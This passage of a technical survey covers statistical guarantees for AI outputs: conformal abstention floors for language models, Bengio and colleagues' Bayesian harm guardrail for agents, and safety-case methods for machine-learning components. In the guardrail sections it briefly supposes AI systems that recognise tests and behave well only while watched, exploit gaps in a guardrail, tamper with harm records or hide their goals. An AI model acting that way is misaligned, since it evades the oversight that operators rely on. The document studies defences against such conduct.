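For factual errors, researchers can calibrate against known correct answers. In *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) have a model answer each question several times, and count a miss if none of the sampled answers is correct. On calibration questions, they compute the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the miss rate for one sample per question, then two, and so on, and choose the smallest number of samples that brings the limit down to α. If even the largest number they allow is not enough, the method gives no guarantee. A second calibration removes doubtful answers from the sets. This removes every correct answer from at most a fraction β of the sets that had one. The combined miss rate is then at most α + β − αβ. On the TriviaQA quiz questions, with α and β both set to 5%, the limit was 9.75%, and five models missed between 7.7% and 8.9%.

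A prediction set still leaves the user to choose among its answers. Other methods give one reply and delete its weakest claims. As Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, these methods split a reply into claims, score each one, and use risk control to set the threshold for deletion. The loss might be 1, for example, for any reply that still contains a false claim. The filtered reply may be incomplete or useless, especially when later claims depend on earlier ones, as in a mathematical solution. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore select whole replies with high scores instead of deleting claims. The model may have no high-scoring reply, so they also let it abstain, which counts as error-free by definition.

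A system that never answers would satisfy this kind of guarantee, so a user needs to know how often a given system will have to abstain to meet it.

### The abstention floor

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives a minimum for a system in which a model extracts information or answers questions and each output has a reliability score. The system gives the output if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Here μ is the model's base error rate, meaning its average error if it answered everything, and α is the highest acceptable error rate among the outputs the system gives.

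Let a be the fraction of cases in which the system abstains. The outputs it gives make up a fraction 1 − a of all cases and contribute at most α(1 − a) to the base error. The outputs it withholds contribute at most a, which happens if every one of them is completely wrong. Together these must account for the whole base error:

μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a, and therefore a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

With μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10, the floor on the abstention rate is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. In 1,000 cases the model makes 240 errors. If the system withholds 156 outputs and all of them are wrong, 84 errors remain among 844 outputs, which is just under 10%. If the system sometimes withholds correct outputs because the score is imperfect, it must abstain more often. If the score carries no information about errors, 24% of the outputs that pass are wrong wherever the threshold lies, and the system can meet the target only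 by always abstaining.

The algebra is elementary, as Kotte says, and it applies to any method that selects among a model's existing outputs, conformal or not. More calibration data does not lower the floor, but a better model does because it changes μ. A system like C-SafeGen also changes μ, by rewriting the output, so it might lower the floor too.

### How often certification succeeds

Kotte then tried to certify six openly available models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets. The tasks were finding names in text, answering questions, choosing among multiple-choice answers and filling in structured data fields. Combining the models and datasets with up to six reliability scores and four error targets from 5% to 20% gave 716 configurations. In each, Kotte used 60% of the data for calibration and set δ = 0.1. The procedure tests thresholds from the strictest downwards and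 stops at the first failure, which keeps the chance of a false certificate at δ despite the repeated testing.

The number of certified configurations depended somewhat on the statistical test. Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 (7.1%), a bound that uses the observed variance certified 72 (10.1%), and a betting test certified 80 (11.2%). The betting test starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the next calibration output will have an error below α. If the true error rate is α or more, the chance that the money ever grows to 1/δ, here ten units, is at most δ, so reaching ten units certifies the configuration. At a 10% target, if every output is correct, the betting test certifies a configuration after 49 outputs, the variance-based bound after 71 and Hoeffding's inequality after 150.

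In the main run, no certified configuration exceeded its target on the test data. Over five random splits of the data, one of the 409 certificates from the betting test failed, well within the permitted 10%. So the certificates held when calibration and test data came from the same dataset, but few configurations received one. At the 10% target, almost all of those that did were on the structured-data task. The table gives averages over the five smaller models. Its last column shows roughly how often the best reliability score ranks a good output above a bad one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

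| Task | Base error (μ) | Minimum abstention at α = 0.10 | Ranking by the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news text | 36% | 28% | 0.71 |
| Names in social media posts | 48% | 42% | 0.65 |
| Trivia questions | 44% | 38% | 0.82 |
| Questions from web searches | 80% | 78% | 0.81 |
| Multiple choice, humanities | 33% | 26% | 0.67 |
| Structured data fields | 3% | 0% | 0.82 |

The models' own confidence gave little warning. On the web-search questions it averaged 81%, about the same as the error rate.

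The floor can only partly explain why so few configurations passed, though Kotte presents it as the reason. The largest model had a base error of 24% on names in news text, so a score that ranked its outputs perfectly would have let it answer 84% of cases at the 10% target, yet it received no certificate at that target. Kotte had only two scores for this model, both computed from token probabilities, and on that task those scores ranked outputs barely better than chance (about 0.54, averaged over models). The same model passed at a target of 25%, and at 30% it no longer had to abstain, as expected when the target exceeds the base error. Across all models, 28% of the name-finding configurations and 13% of the question-answering ones received certificates at a 40% target. A system that is wrong 40% of the time may be good enough for sorting documents, but few people would call it safe.

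Kotte also calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, moving from news text to social media posts, from news text to Wikipedia, and from trivia to web-search questions. The error rate among the outputs given exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers, and adjusting the threshold during use left the count at 14. In the two exceptions, the model abstained almost every time. In four of the 16, the outputs that passed the fixed threshold were worse than the model's average output on the new dataset, so the score was a misleading guide to which outputs to keep.

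These figures come from a preprint by a single independent researcher. Kotte reports that an earlier version of the code searched for thresholds without the stopping rule that the proof relies on, and that corrected code produced the published results. But several supporting tables still contain values from what the paper calls the original run.

In the 16 transfers, the new text differed from the calibration text and was also hard for every model, with base errors between 40% and 84%. Even with a perfect score, the system would have had to withhold at least a third of its outputs to meet the target. None of the transfers was to a dataset on which the model's base error was below 10%, so they cannot show how often a change of data alone would cause a certificate to fail.

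## The view that harm can be bounded one decision at a time

Most of the guarantees discussed so far are averages over many trips, episodes or prompts. An operator deciding whether to let an AI system take a particular action would prefer a bound for that action. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), Yoshua Bengio argues that ordinary safety tests are spot checks. Conditions in use may differ from those in the test, and a capable system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. He wants a guardrail that would compute a bound on the risk of each proposed action just before the system takes it, and reject the action if the bound is too high.

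*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the mathematics. No method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without some assumption about where the data come from. The paper assumes that the true theory of the world is among the theories the guardrail considers.

### The most pessimistic plausible theory

A theory here assigns a probability to every possible series of observations and to the event that a given action causes harm. Each theory v starts with a prior weight P(v), and the weights add up to 1. When data D arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory assigned to those data, then rescales the results to add up to 1 again. The rescaled weight is the posterior weight P(v | D).

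Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the members vote, the one who is right may lose. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, that estimate cannot be too low. But a large committee will have a member who objects to everything, so the guardrail should consider only theories that fit the data reasonably well.

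Suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm if the valve opens |
|---|---|---|
| A: the pipe is empty | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| B: the pipe holds water | 0.25 | 1% |
| C: the pipe holds acid | 0.05 | 60% |

The weighted average is 3.3%, so a guardrail that used the average would open the valve. Bengio and colleagues instead rank theories by posterior weight and count a theory as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction λ (α in their notation) of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With λ = 0.01, theory C is plausible, and the guardrail blocks the action because of C's 60% estimate. With λ = 0.10, theory C is excluded, the highest remaining estimate is 1%, and the valve opens.

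### What the propositions guarantee

The simplest setting has independent observations from one fixed source. If the true theory v* has a positive prior weight and the theories are distinct and countable, its posterior weight tends to 1 as data accumulate. Here the guardrail doesn't need a cut-off. Write h(v) for the chance of harm under theory v, and let w be the theory with the largest product P(v | D)·h(v). Once v* has the largest posterior weight,

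P(v* | D)·h(w) ≥ P(w | D)·h(w) ≥ P(v* | D)·h(v*),

and dividing by P(v* | D) gives h(w) ≥ h(v*). So from some point on, the guardrail's estimate is never below the true risk. The proposition doesn't say when that point comes, and an engineer cannot observe it. Before then the rule can fail. If v* has a weight of 0.05 and puts the risk at 60%, while a false theory has a weight of 0.95 and puts it at 4%, the products are 0.030 and 0.038. The guardrail then uses 4% and lets the action through.

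An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it has done. The posterior weight of the true theory, v*, therefore need not tend to 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its starting value. As data arrive, 1/P(v* | D) never rises on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, by the same inequality that supports the betting test in the previous section. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of v* never falls below δ·P(v*).

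If λ is smaller than δ·P(v*), the true theory then stays in the plausible set throughout, and the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true risk. For a given λ, this holds with probability at least

1 − λ/P(v*).

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no plausible set. This bound is the largest product P(v | D)·h(v) divided by δ·P(v*). It can easily exceed 1, in which case it is uninformative.

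The stronger bound covers every action at every moment, including actions the agent chose because they seemed to exploit gaps in the guardrail, and it doesn't require exchangeability. The remaining chance of failure comes from the data. With probability up to λ/P(v*), misleading early observations cause the guardrail to exclude the true theory, and it may then be wrong about many actions in a row.

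### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues test the rules on a bandit, a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of ten arms and receives a reward. Each arm has ten known features, each 0 or 1. A hidden list v*, also of ten zeros and ones, determines which features count towards the reward. An arm's expected reward is the number of these features it has, and actual rewards vary around this with a standard deviation of 1.

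If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes, which counts as a death and ends the episode. The limit equals the expected reward of the best arm, averaged over many random machines, so on a typical machine pulling that arm causes an explosion about half the time. The agent favours arms that it expects to give high rewards, so seeking reward conflicts with staying safe. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls.

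There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the agent starts with equal weight on each, so P(v*) = 1/1024 and the guarantee is 1 − 1024λ. At λ = 0.0001 this is about 90%. It falls to −0.024 at λ = 0.001 and −101.4 at λ = 0.1. Probabilities are never negative, so the guarantee is uninformative at both values. A 95% guarantee requires λ to be at most 0.05/1024, about 0.00005.

Such a small cut-off makes wrong theories slow to remove. Suppose two hidden lists imply expected rewards that differ by 1 on some arm. Each pull of that arm shifts the log of the ratio of their weights by 0.5 on average, in favour of the true list. Reducing the false list's weight to 0.00005 of the true one's takes about 20 pulls, which is most of an episode. More data would help a great deal, because the number of pulls needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of theories. Doubling the number of theories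 would add between one and two pulls.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail, with several limits on the chance of an explosion. If a guardrail rejected every arm, the episode ended.

| Guardrail's estimate of the risk | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True risk, from knowing v* | Near zero at strict limits, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over all theories | Zero at strict limits, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true risk |
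| Theory with the largest product | Low | Low |
| Plausible set, λ near 0 | Low, because it rejects almost every arm | Low |
| Plausible set, middling λ | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
| Plausible set, λ near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths cut it short |

Even the guardrail that uses the true probability of harm allows many deaths at the 10% limit, because risks compound over an episode just as misses do over repeated predictions. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls has about a 93% chance of dying.

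The propositions give a guarantee only for λ below about 0.001, at the end of the range where the guardrail rejects nearly everything. At intermediate values of λ, the guardrail sometimes had more deaths and less reward than the plain average, and sometimes fewer deaths and more reward. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the pessimistic rule to the average unless one is willing to give up most of the reward.

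In a separate run of 10,000 episodes, the agent pulled arms at random without rejections or deaths, and the researchers checked how often the plausible set's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. At large λ, this happened much more often than the formula guarantees, but the high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimate at large λ was usually too low. Once the guarantee for individual actions is empty, only an average remains, and here it hid underestimates of the most serious risks.

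### If the true theory is missing

Both propositions require the true theory to have a positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and a predictor that considers only two biased ones. If one theory gives heads a 70% chance and the other gives it 30%, with equal prior weights, the ratio of the first theory's posterior weight to the second's is (0.7/0.3) raised to the power of heads minus tails. A fair coin will eventually produce six more heads than tails, which reduces the second theory's weight to about 0.006. With λ = 0.01, that theory drops out. If tails means harm, the guardrail then puts the risk at 30%, although it is 50%. Later the weights will shift to favor the second theory, and they will keep reversing however much data is collected.

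*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 forum note, calls the argument circular. Knowing that the list contains an adequate theory of an open-ended world would require checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. This is a fair objection to any short list, but a longer list may avoid it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes including every causal model that anyone could write in language, mathematics or code, with more prior weight on shorter ones. Every known scientific theory would then be on the list, but the true theory's weight would be minute, and λ would have to be even smaller.

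Theories that the data never contradict are then a bigger problem than slow learning. However much data the guardrail has, some simple theory will fit all of it and still predict disaster from a harmless action, which can make the guardrail overcautious. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this first among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could show the system safe behaviour.

Pessimism has an advantage when the records of harm are unreliable. H might mean "harm occurred" in one theory and "someone recorded harm" in another. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories, and with a small enough λ both very probably stay in the plausible set. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

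Computation is the other large difficulty. A program can enumerate 1,024 hidden lists, but not all theories of a chemical plant. Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the posterior weights, and they acknowledge that finding the plausible set is much harder than approximating the weights. The network will make errors, and an agent might learn to exploit them. In a forum post introducing *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a co-author agrees that obtaining the Bayesian predictor is the hard part, and describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", not "a formal proof of safety". Bengio is more hopeful because the approximation improves with computing power alone, so more powerful computers could make the guardrail safer. However, more computing power would not rule out theories that cannot be distinguished using the existing data.

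### A guarantee relative to a world model

The guardrail is part of a broader programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes how the system's environment behaves, a safety specification states what the system must or must not do, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee may be a formal proof, a bound on a probability or a result that holds in the limit. The world model only needs to be detailed enough for the specification and the intended use.

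In the Bayesian version, the weighted list of theories is the world model and the harm event H is the specification. The verifier checks one action at a time, comparing its highest plausible risk with the limit. A guarantee that holds in the world model can still fail in the world if the model is wrong. The propositions partly address this problem by bounding the chance that the true theory drops out of the plausible set, but only if that theory was on the list at the start.

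### From the worst theory to a single estimate

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and several of the same colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts without pursuing goals and can screen another system's actions. They write that more research is needed to establish whether such screening would guarantee absolute safety, especially if the other system hides its goals. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing Scientist AI, and the 2026 paper sets out the safety argument for it.

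In the new guardrail, a neural network learns to approximate the posterior probability of any statement, and the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far. It no longer searches for the worst plausible theory, so its prediction for the valve would be close to the 3.3% average rather than the 60%. This approach is much easier to compute, but it lacks the feature that protected the plant if theory C was true.

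The main theorem also concerns a different risk, that training produces a predictor which systematically understates harm. The probability of this is at most C·R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

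They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is a poor guide to R. A network that wrongly treats one style of manipulation as harmless could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and the share might then be nearer 1%. They also acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

"Dangerous" in this theorem means dangerous according to the ideal posterior, so a predictor that misses a hazard does not count as dangerous if the data contain no sign of that hazard. The argument leaves out deliberate misuse and honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and it needs a separate assumption that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk. The case for accuracy again holds only on average. With enough computation, the share of queries on which the predictor is confident and the ideal posterior is uncertain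 shrinks towards zero, but rare exceptions may remain.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the researchers have proposed experiments to test those assumptions. Part of the design is still a list of requirements. For example, the system is supposed to learn from data that separate established facts from claims someone has made, but the paper gives no finished algorithm for producing such data. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models.

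## The view that uncertainty estimates are one item in a safety case

Safety engineers in Europe have written safety cases for decades, and British nuclear regulation requires them. For these engineers, a bound on a model's errors is low-level evidence within a safety case. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the higher-level arguments that the case also needs.

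Their case starts with the claim that the whole system is acceptably safe. This is too vague to check, so they replace it with the claim that the system meets a list of safety requirements. They add a side-claim that the list is good enough, which needs its own defence. A team of specialists looks for hazards by applying guide words such as "too much", "too little" and "no" to the system's intended behaviour and considering what harm each deviation could cause. Engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident. They work backwards from the tolerable accident rate to a tolerable failure rate for each component.

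Suppose the warehouse robot has a laser scanner as well as a camera, and stops if either detects a person. It can then hit someone only if both miss them. If the scanner misses one person in a hundred and the two fail independently, the camera software can miss a hundred times as many people as it could alone, for the same risk of a strike. The engineers must also justify assuming independence, since dust could blind both sensors. Without this analysis, nobody can tell whether a 5% miss rate for the camera software is acceptable.

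### Two lines of argument

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) describe where an uncertainty estimate fits in a safety case for a learned component. The safety case has two branches. In one, the developers argue that they have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means avoiding and removing faults as far as the cost and effort are justified. In the other, they argue that the probability of a dangerous output is below a numerical target, at a stated level of confidence.

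The numerical branch needs some defence, because safety standards traditionally set no failure probability for software. Unlike hardware, which fails at random, a program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. Kläs and colleagues reply that a learned component is likely to keep some faults however carefully people build it. The faults are fixed, but the inputs that trigger them occur with a probability that engineers can estimate.

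The other branch, the duty to reduce risk as far as practicable, is still needed because it holds developers to a higher standard when they could meet the tolerable failure rate with careless work. Kläs and colleagues imagine a new warning for a danger so small that nobody had bothered to warn of it before. Even a warning that often fails to appear is better than none, so the tolerable failure rate is high.

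Most published safety cases for learned components use only test results in the numerical part of the argument and cover everything else qualitatively. Kläs and colleagues see two dangers in this. Engineers may have to abandon a useful system because its test results alone don't meet the target, even though the system would detect many of its own errors in use. Or they may overestimate safety because their calculation ignores flaws in the test data.

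### The parts of a dangerous output

Their example is a component that looks at a camera image and reports whether there is a stop sign. The dangerous event is an unmarked miss, in which there is a sign, the component reports none, and it doesn't mark the report as doubtful. The target is a probability of at most 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence (δ = 0.0001). Four quantities enter the calculation, given here in simpler letters than theirs:

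- f is the chance that the model misses a stop sign within its intended scope, which is public roads in Germany. Engineers take an upper confidence limit from tests.
- d is the share of those misses that the component marks as doubtful while it is running. This is the place for an uncertainty estimate.
- o is the chance that the component is working outside its scope, for instance because the car has crossed into France or the signs have a new design. Engineers estimate it from fleet data and expert judgement.
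- g is the share of out-of-scope cases that the component detects.

Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the model always fails there. The probability of an unmarked miss is then at most

(1 − o) · f · (1 − d) + o · (1 − g).

(Their printed formula has f · (1 − o − d) as its first part, which makes the total too small by f · o · d. In the example this is about three in ten million.)

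The uncertainty estimator runs on each image during operation, but the engineers have to measure d beforehand. They run the estimator on test images and count how many of the known misses it marks. In the example, it marks 85 of about 200, which gives a lower confidence limit of 30% for d.

If tests are the only evidence and the car never leaves the scope, the model may miss at most 148 of 100,000 test images with stop signs. An out-of-scope probability of 0.05% reduces the permitted value of f from 0.20% to 0.15%. Counting the uncertainty estimate raises this limit to about 0.21%. A GPS check that catches 99% of border crossings raises it to 0.25% if those crossings make up half of the out-of-scope cases. A model that fails the target on test results alone can therefore meet it when these safeguards are included.

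The warehouse robot's person detector shows how the parts trade off. Suppose the target is 0.25%, with invented values of f = 0.4%, d = 60%, o = 0.1% (the lights fail, or somebody rides a scooter) and g = 50% (a light sensor detects the dark).

| Evidence counted | Calculation | Chance of an unmarked miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.004 | 0.40% |
| Tests and out-of-scope use | 0.999 × 0.004 + 0.001 | 0.50% |
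| The same, with the uncertainty estimate | 0.999 × 0.004 × 0.4 + 0.001 | 0.26% |
| The same, with the light sensor | 0.999 × 0.004 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 0.5 | 0.21% |

The uncertainty estimate makes the largest difference, but it reduces only the risk within the scope. Even if it marked every miss there, a 0.05% risk from scooters would remain. The formula also has no term for false alarms, so a component can reach d = 100% by marking every image as doubtful.

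Software that compares each new image with the test images might detect the scooter. Kläs and colleagues recommend such detectors as a last line of defence, but they doubt that engineers should count them in g. Measuring their detection rate would require a representative sample of out-of-scope images, which nobody has. By contrast, engineers know exactly which condition a GPS check detects and can estimate how often it works.

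### Flaws in the test data

The tests count misses correctly only if the images are labelled correctly. Kläs and colleagues assume that 0.1% of the labels are wrong and, to be safe, that each wrong label hides a miss. They therefore add 0.1% to the failure rate from the tests. With no other safeguards, this lowers the permitted number of misses in 100,000 images from 148 to 63.

When Kläs and colleagues combine label errors with the uncertainty estimate, they subtract the same 0.1% from the permitted failure rate, which falls from 0.21% to 0.11%. This step seems too lenient, because it assumes that the estimator marks hidden misses as often as known ones, and the engineers could only count marks among the known ones. Kläs and colleagues themselves observe that the model often gets hard-to-label images wrong. If the estimator marks none of the hidden misses, the permitted rate is about 0.07%.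 In the warehouse, label errors of 0.05% would bring the total to 0.23% if the estimator marks hidden misses as often as known ones, and to 0.26% if it marks none of them. Whether the robot passes would therefore depend on an assumption about images whose labels nobody has corrected.

The overall confidence is also slightly lower than Kläs and colleagues state. The limits on f and d each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 0.02%. The value of o usually depends on experts, whom Kläs and colleagues ask to be suitably pessimistic. These corrections are small and the scheme is sensible, but in 2022 it was still a proposal with made-up numbers and had yet to be tried on a real system.

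### A prediction set in the same place

Kläs and colleagues do not prescribe a particular uncertainty estimate, so a conformal prediction set would do. Suppose the component outputs a set of labels, and the car drives on only if the set contains "no stop sign" and nothing else. Engineers calibrate the sets on images that do show a stop sign, much as Luo and colleagues calibrated their alarms on dangerous episodes. An unmarked miss within the scope is then a case in which the set omits the true label, so the permitted miss rate α bounds the product f · (1 − d), and the engineers no longer have to estimate f and d separately.

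The calculation also determines the required α. If the out-of-scope probability o is 0.05% and there is no way to detect such cases, a target of 0.2% leaves 0.15% for α. With sets calibrated at the usual 5%, the bound on unmarked misses would be about 25 times the target. The stated confidence also requires the version of the guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ over calibration samples. The conformal guarantee therefore supports a specific step in the argument, but the required α comes from the fault tree, and someone still has to estimate o.

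### Weighting failures by how often each situation occurs

Kläs and colleagues use a single failure rate for everything within the scope. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide it up. They split the possible inputs into small regions, estimate the failure rate in each, and weight it by the probability that an input in use falls in that region. Software engineers call this distribution of inputs the operational profile. If q_i is the share of use in region i and e_i the failure rate there, the probability that the next input causes a failure is

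q_1 · e_1 + q_2 · e_2 + … + q_m · e_m.

Here is the sum for the warehouse, with three large regions and invented numbers:

| Region | Share of use | Local miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Ends of aisles | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Loading dock | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.38% |

More than half of the misses happen at the dock, where the robot does 1% of its work. If the dock's share rises to 5% and the open floor's share falls to 86%, the total rises to about 1.2%, even though the model hasn't changed. Marginal coverage is also a weighted sum, but its weights come from whatever is in the calibration set. In Zhao and colleagues' version the weights are explicit, so an assessor can dispute them. They are also fairly easy to estimate, because recordings from use don't need to be labelled for this.

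The regions in the actual method are much smaller than a loading dock. Zhao and colleagues measure the smallest distance between two examples with different labels and make each region, or "cell", smaller than that, so that every input in a cell should have the same true label. They then draw random inputs from each cell and count the model's errors. This tests whether the model stays correct when the input changes slightly, which an ordinary test set does not check systematically.

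They tried the method on three artificial datasets of points in a square, one of them from a Siemens challenge, and on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs).

| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Estimated failure probability in use |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.52% |
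| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.44% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to robustness. The networks trained on points resist small input changes well, while the image networks resist them badly. But if test inputs follow the operational profile, ordinary test error also estimates the probability in the last column. For the sparse points, the test error is almost ten times the probability listed there.

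Cells that contain no data may account for part of this. Zhao and colleagues have no true label for such a cell, so they use the label that the network gives most often there. A cell in which the network is always wrong then counts as free of errors. The discrepancy is widest for the sparse points and narrowest for the dense ones, as we would expect if this explanation is right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a strong assumption if the network does worse than guessing in some regions, which are the regions a safety assessor is looking for.

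Their confidence limits also need checking. For the Siemens points, the 97.5% upper limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The limit equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the printed variance, but their formula uses the square root of the variance. If the printed variance is correct, the limit should be about 0.88%. If the column contains standard deviations instead, the limit matches the formula but is still far below the test error.

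The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels in an image, so Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers and examined only the most frequently used cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. They gave no confidence limits for either dataset. They describe most of the obstacles, such as estimating the operational profile of images and finding true labels for new inputs, as inherent to assessing deep learning. They also doubt that anyone has an equally rigorous method with weaker assumptions.

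### Gaps that an interval cannot fill

Both calculations assume that engineers know what the system should do and where it will operate. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) ask how to assure AI-based autonomous systems as thoroughly as conventional safety-critical ones. They look for the causes of uncertainty in the safety argument itself, and identify extensions to conventional methods that together "may go some way to reducing" the gaps.

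*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, describes Burton and Herd's account, in which an unpredictable environment and a complex system together produce "assurance uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether a safety claim holds. This is broader than the uncertainty a prediction interval expresses. The paper equates it with residual risk and concludes that engineers must keep monitoring the system in the field. A conformal guarantee with a stated δ quantifies one source of this doubt, the chance of an unlucky calibration sample, but not the chance that the calibration data came from streets unlike those where the system will drive.

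Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, trace the difficulty to three sources: errors in the functions that perceive and decide, imperfect sensors, and an open environment where unforeseen conditions arise. Uncertainty estimates help most with errors in perception and decision. Rueß and Burton want an emergency braking system to attach confidence levels to the position and movement of every relevant object, and if possible to the claim that its picture of the road contains no "ghost" objects. Sensors can also mislead the system, as when lens flare distorts an image or a manhole cover produces a false radar reflection. Calibrated intervals account for such faults at the rate they occur in the calibration data. The intervals help little with unforeseen conditions, because their width reflects only the conditions in that data.

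An open environment also leads to what *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the semantic gap, where the normal conditions for fully specifying a system's intended function are missing. Rueß and Burton describe it as a discrepancy between the function people intend and the one they specify. For emergency braking, engineers might define a set of safe states and prove that braking from any safe state ends in a safe state. An accurate interval for the distance to the car ahead helps the system determine whether it is in a safe state. But if the engineers forgot about ice when they defined the set, the car can still slide into the one in front even if the interval always contains the true distance.

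*Mind the Gaps* also describes a responsibility gap, where the normal conditions for holding a person morally responsible for harm are absent. A more accurate interval doesn't create those conditions, though a record of the uncertainty the system reported might help an investigator establish what the operator knew.

Rueß and Burton propose that engineers make a system "as certain as reasonably possible", a principle similar to how British safety law treats risk. They describe their paper as sketchy and speculative in places, and the principle has the same weakness as the British approach, since people can disagree about what is reasonable. Its advantage is that it applies to doubts that nobody can express as a probability, such as whether the list of hazards is complete.

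### What standards and the law ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its chapter on deriving safety requirements includes a clause titled "Derivation of refined AI safety requirements to manage uncertainty". The chapter on assurance arguments has a clause on "the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments", a division similar to the two branches of Kläs and colleagues. Other chapters cover data, testing, safety analysis and measures during operation, including periodic re-evaluation of the whole argument.

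The specification applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO says its purpose is to help manufacturers make a convincing claim for "the absence of unreasonable risk". An annex to ISO's August 2024 draft contains an example argument for a vehicle function that uses machine learning. The argument includes "assurance claim points", where the engineer adds support for an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. In an argument that used conformal prediction, the assumption of exchangeability would be an obvious place for one.

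The trade publication All About Industries concludes from the specification that no single metric or final test report can establish the safety of an AI system. It compares an inadequate model to a map with a missing road, which is incomplete but not defective like a broken gear. A manufacturer needs evidence from the requirements, architecture, datasets, tests, runtime safeguards and monitoring in service.

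BSI, the British standards body, lists a document on uncertainty quantification for AI systems among its standards projects. The document contains requirements, and its introduction states that training data often cannot represent the whole intended domain of use, so a system will meet situations its developers did not cover well. It recommends good uncertainty estimates to support "better runtime monitoring". Supporting monitoring is also the role of d in the stop-sign formula, and it is a more modest role than proving safety.

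European law is less specific. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and their instructions for use to declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. It has no clause on uncertainty estimates. A manufacturer could presumably declare a coverage rate as one of the metrics, but would still have to show that the level was appropriate for the use.

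## The view that coverage is not evidence of safety

Engineers who write safety cases count a conformal guarantee as evidence, but give it a small role. In a series of blog posts in early 2024, Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, questioned whether such guarantees are much help to anyone who has to make a decision. Jessica Hullman, who studies how people make decisions with data and models, summarises the posts and replies to them in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024). She accepts the limitations Recht lists but not his conclusion.

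### One patient, one decision

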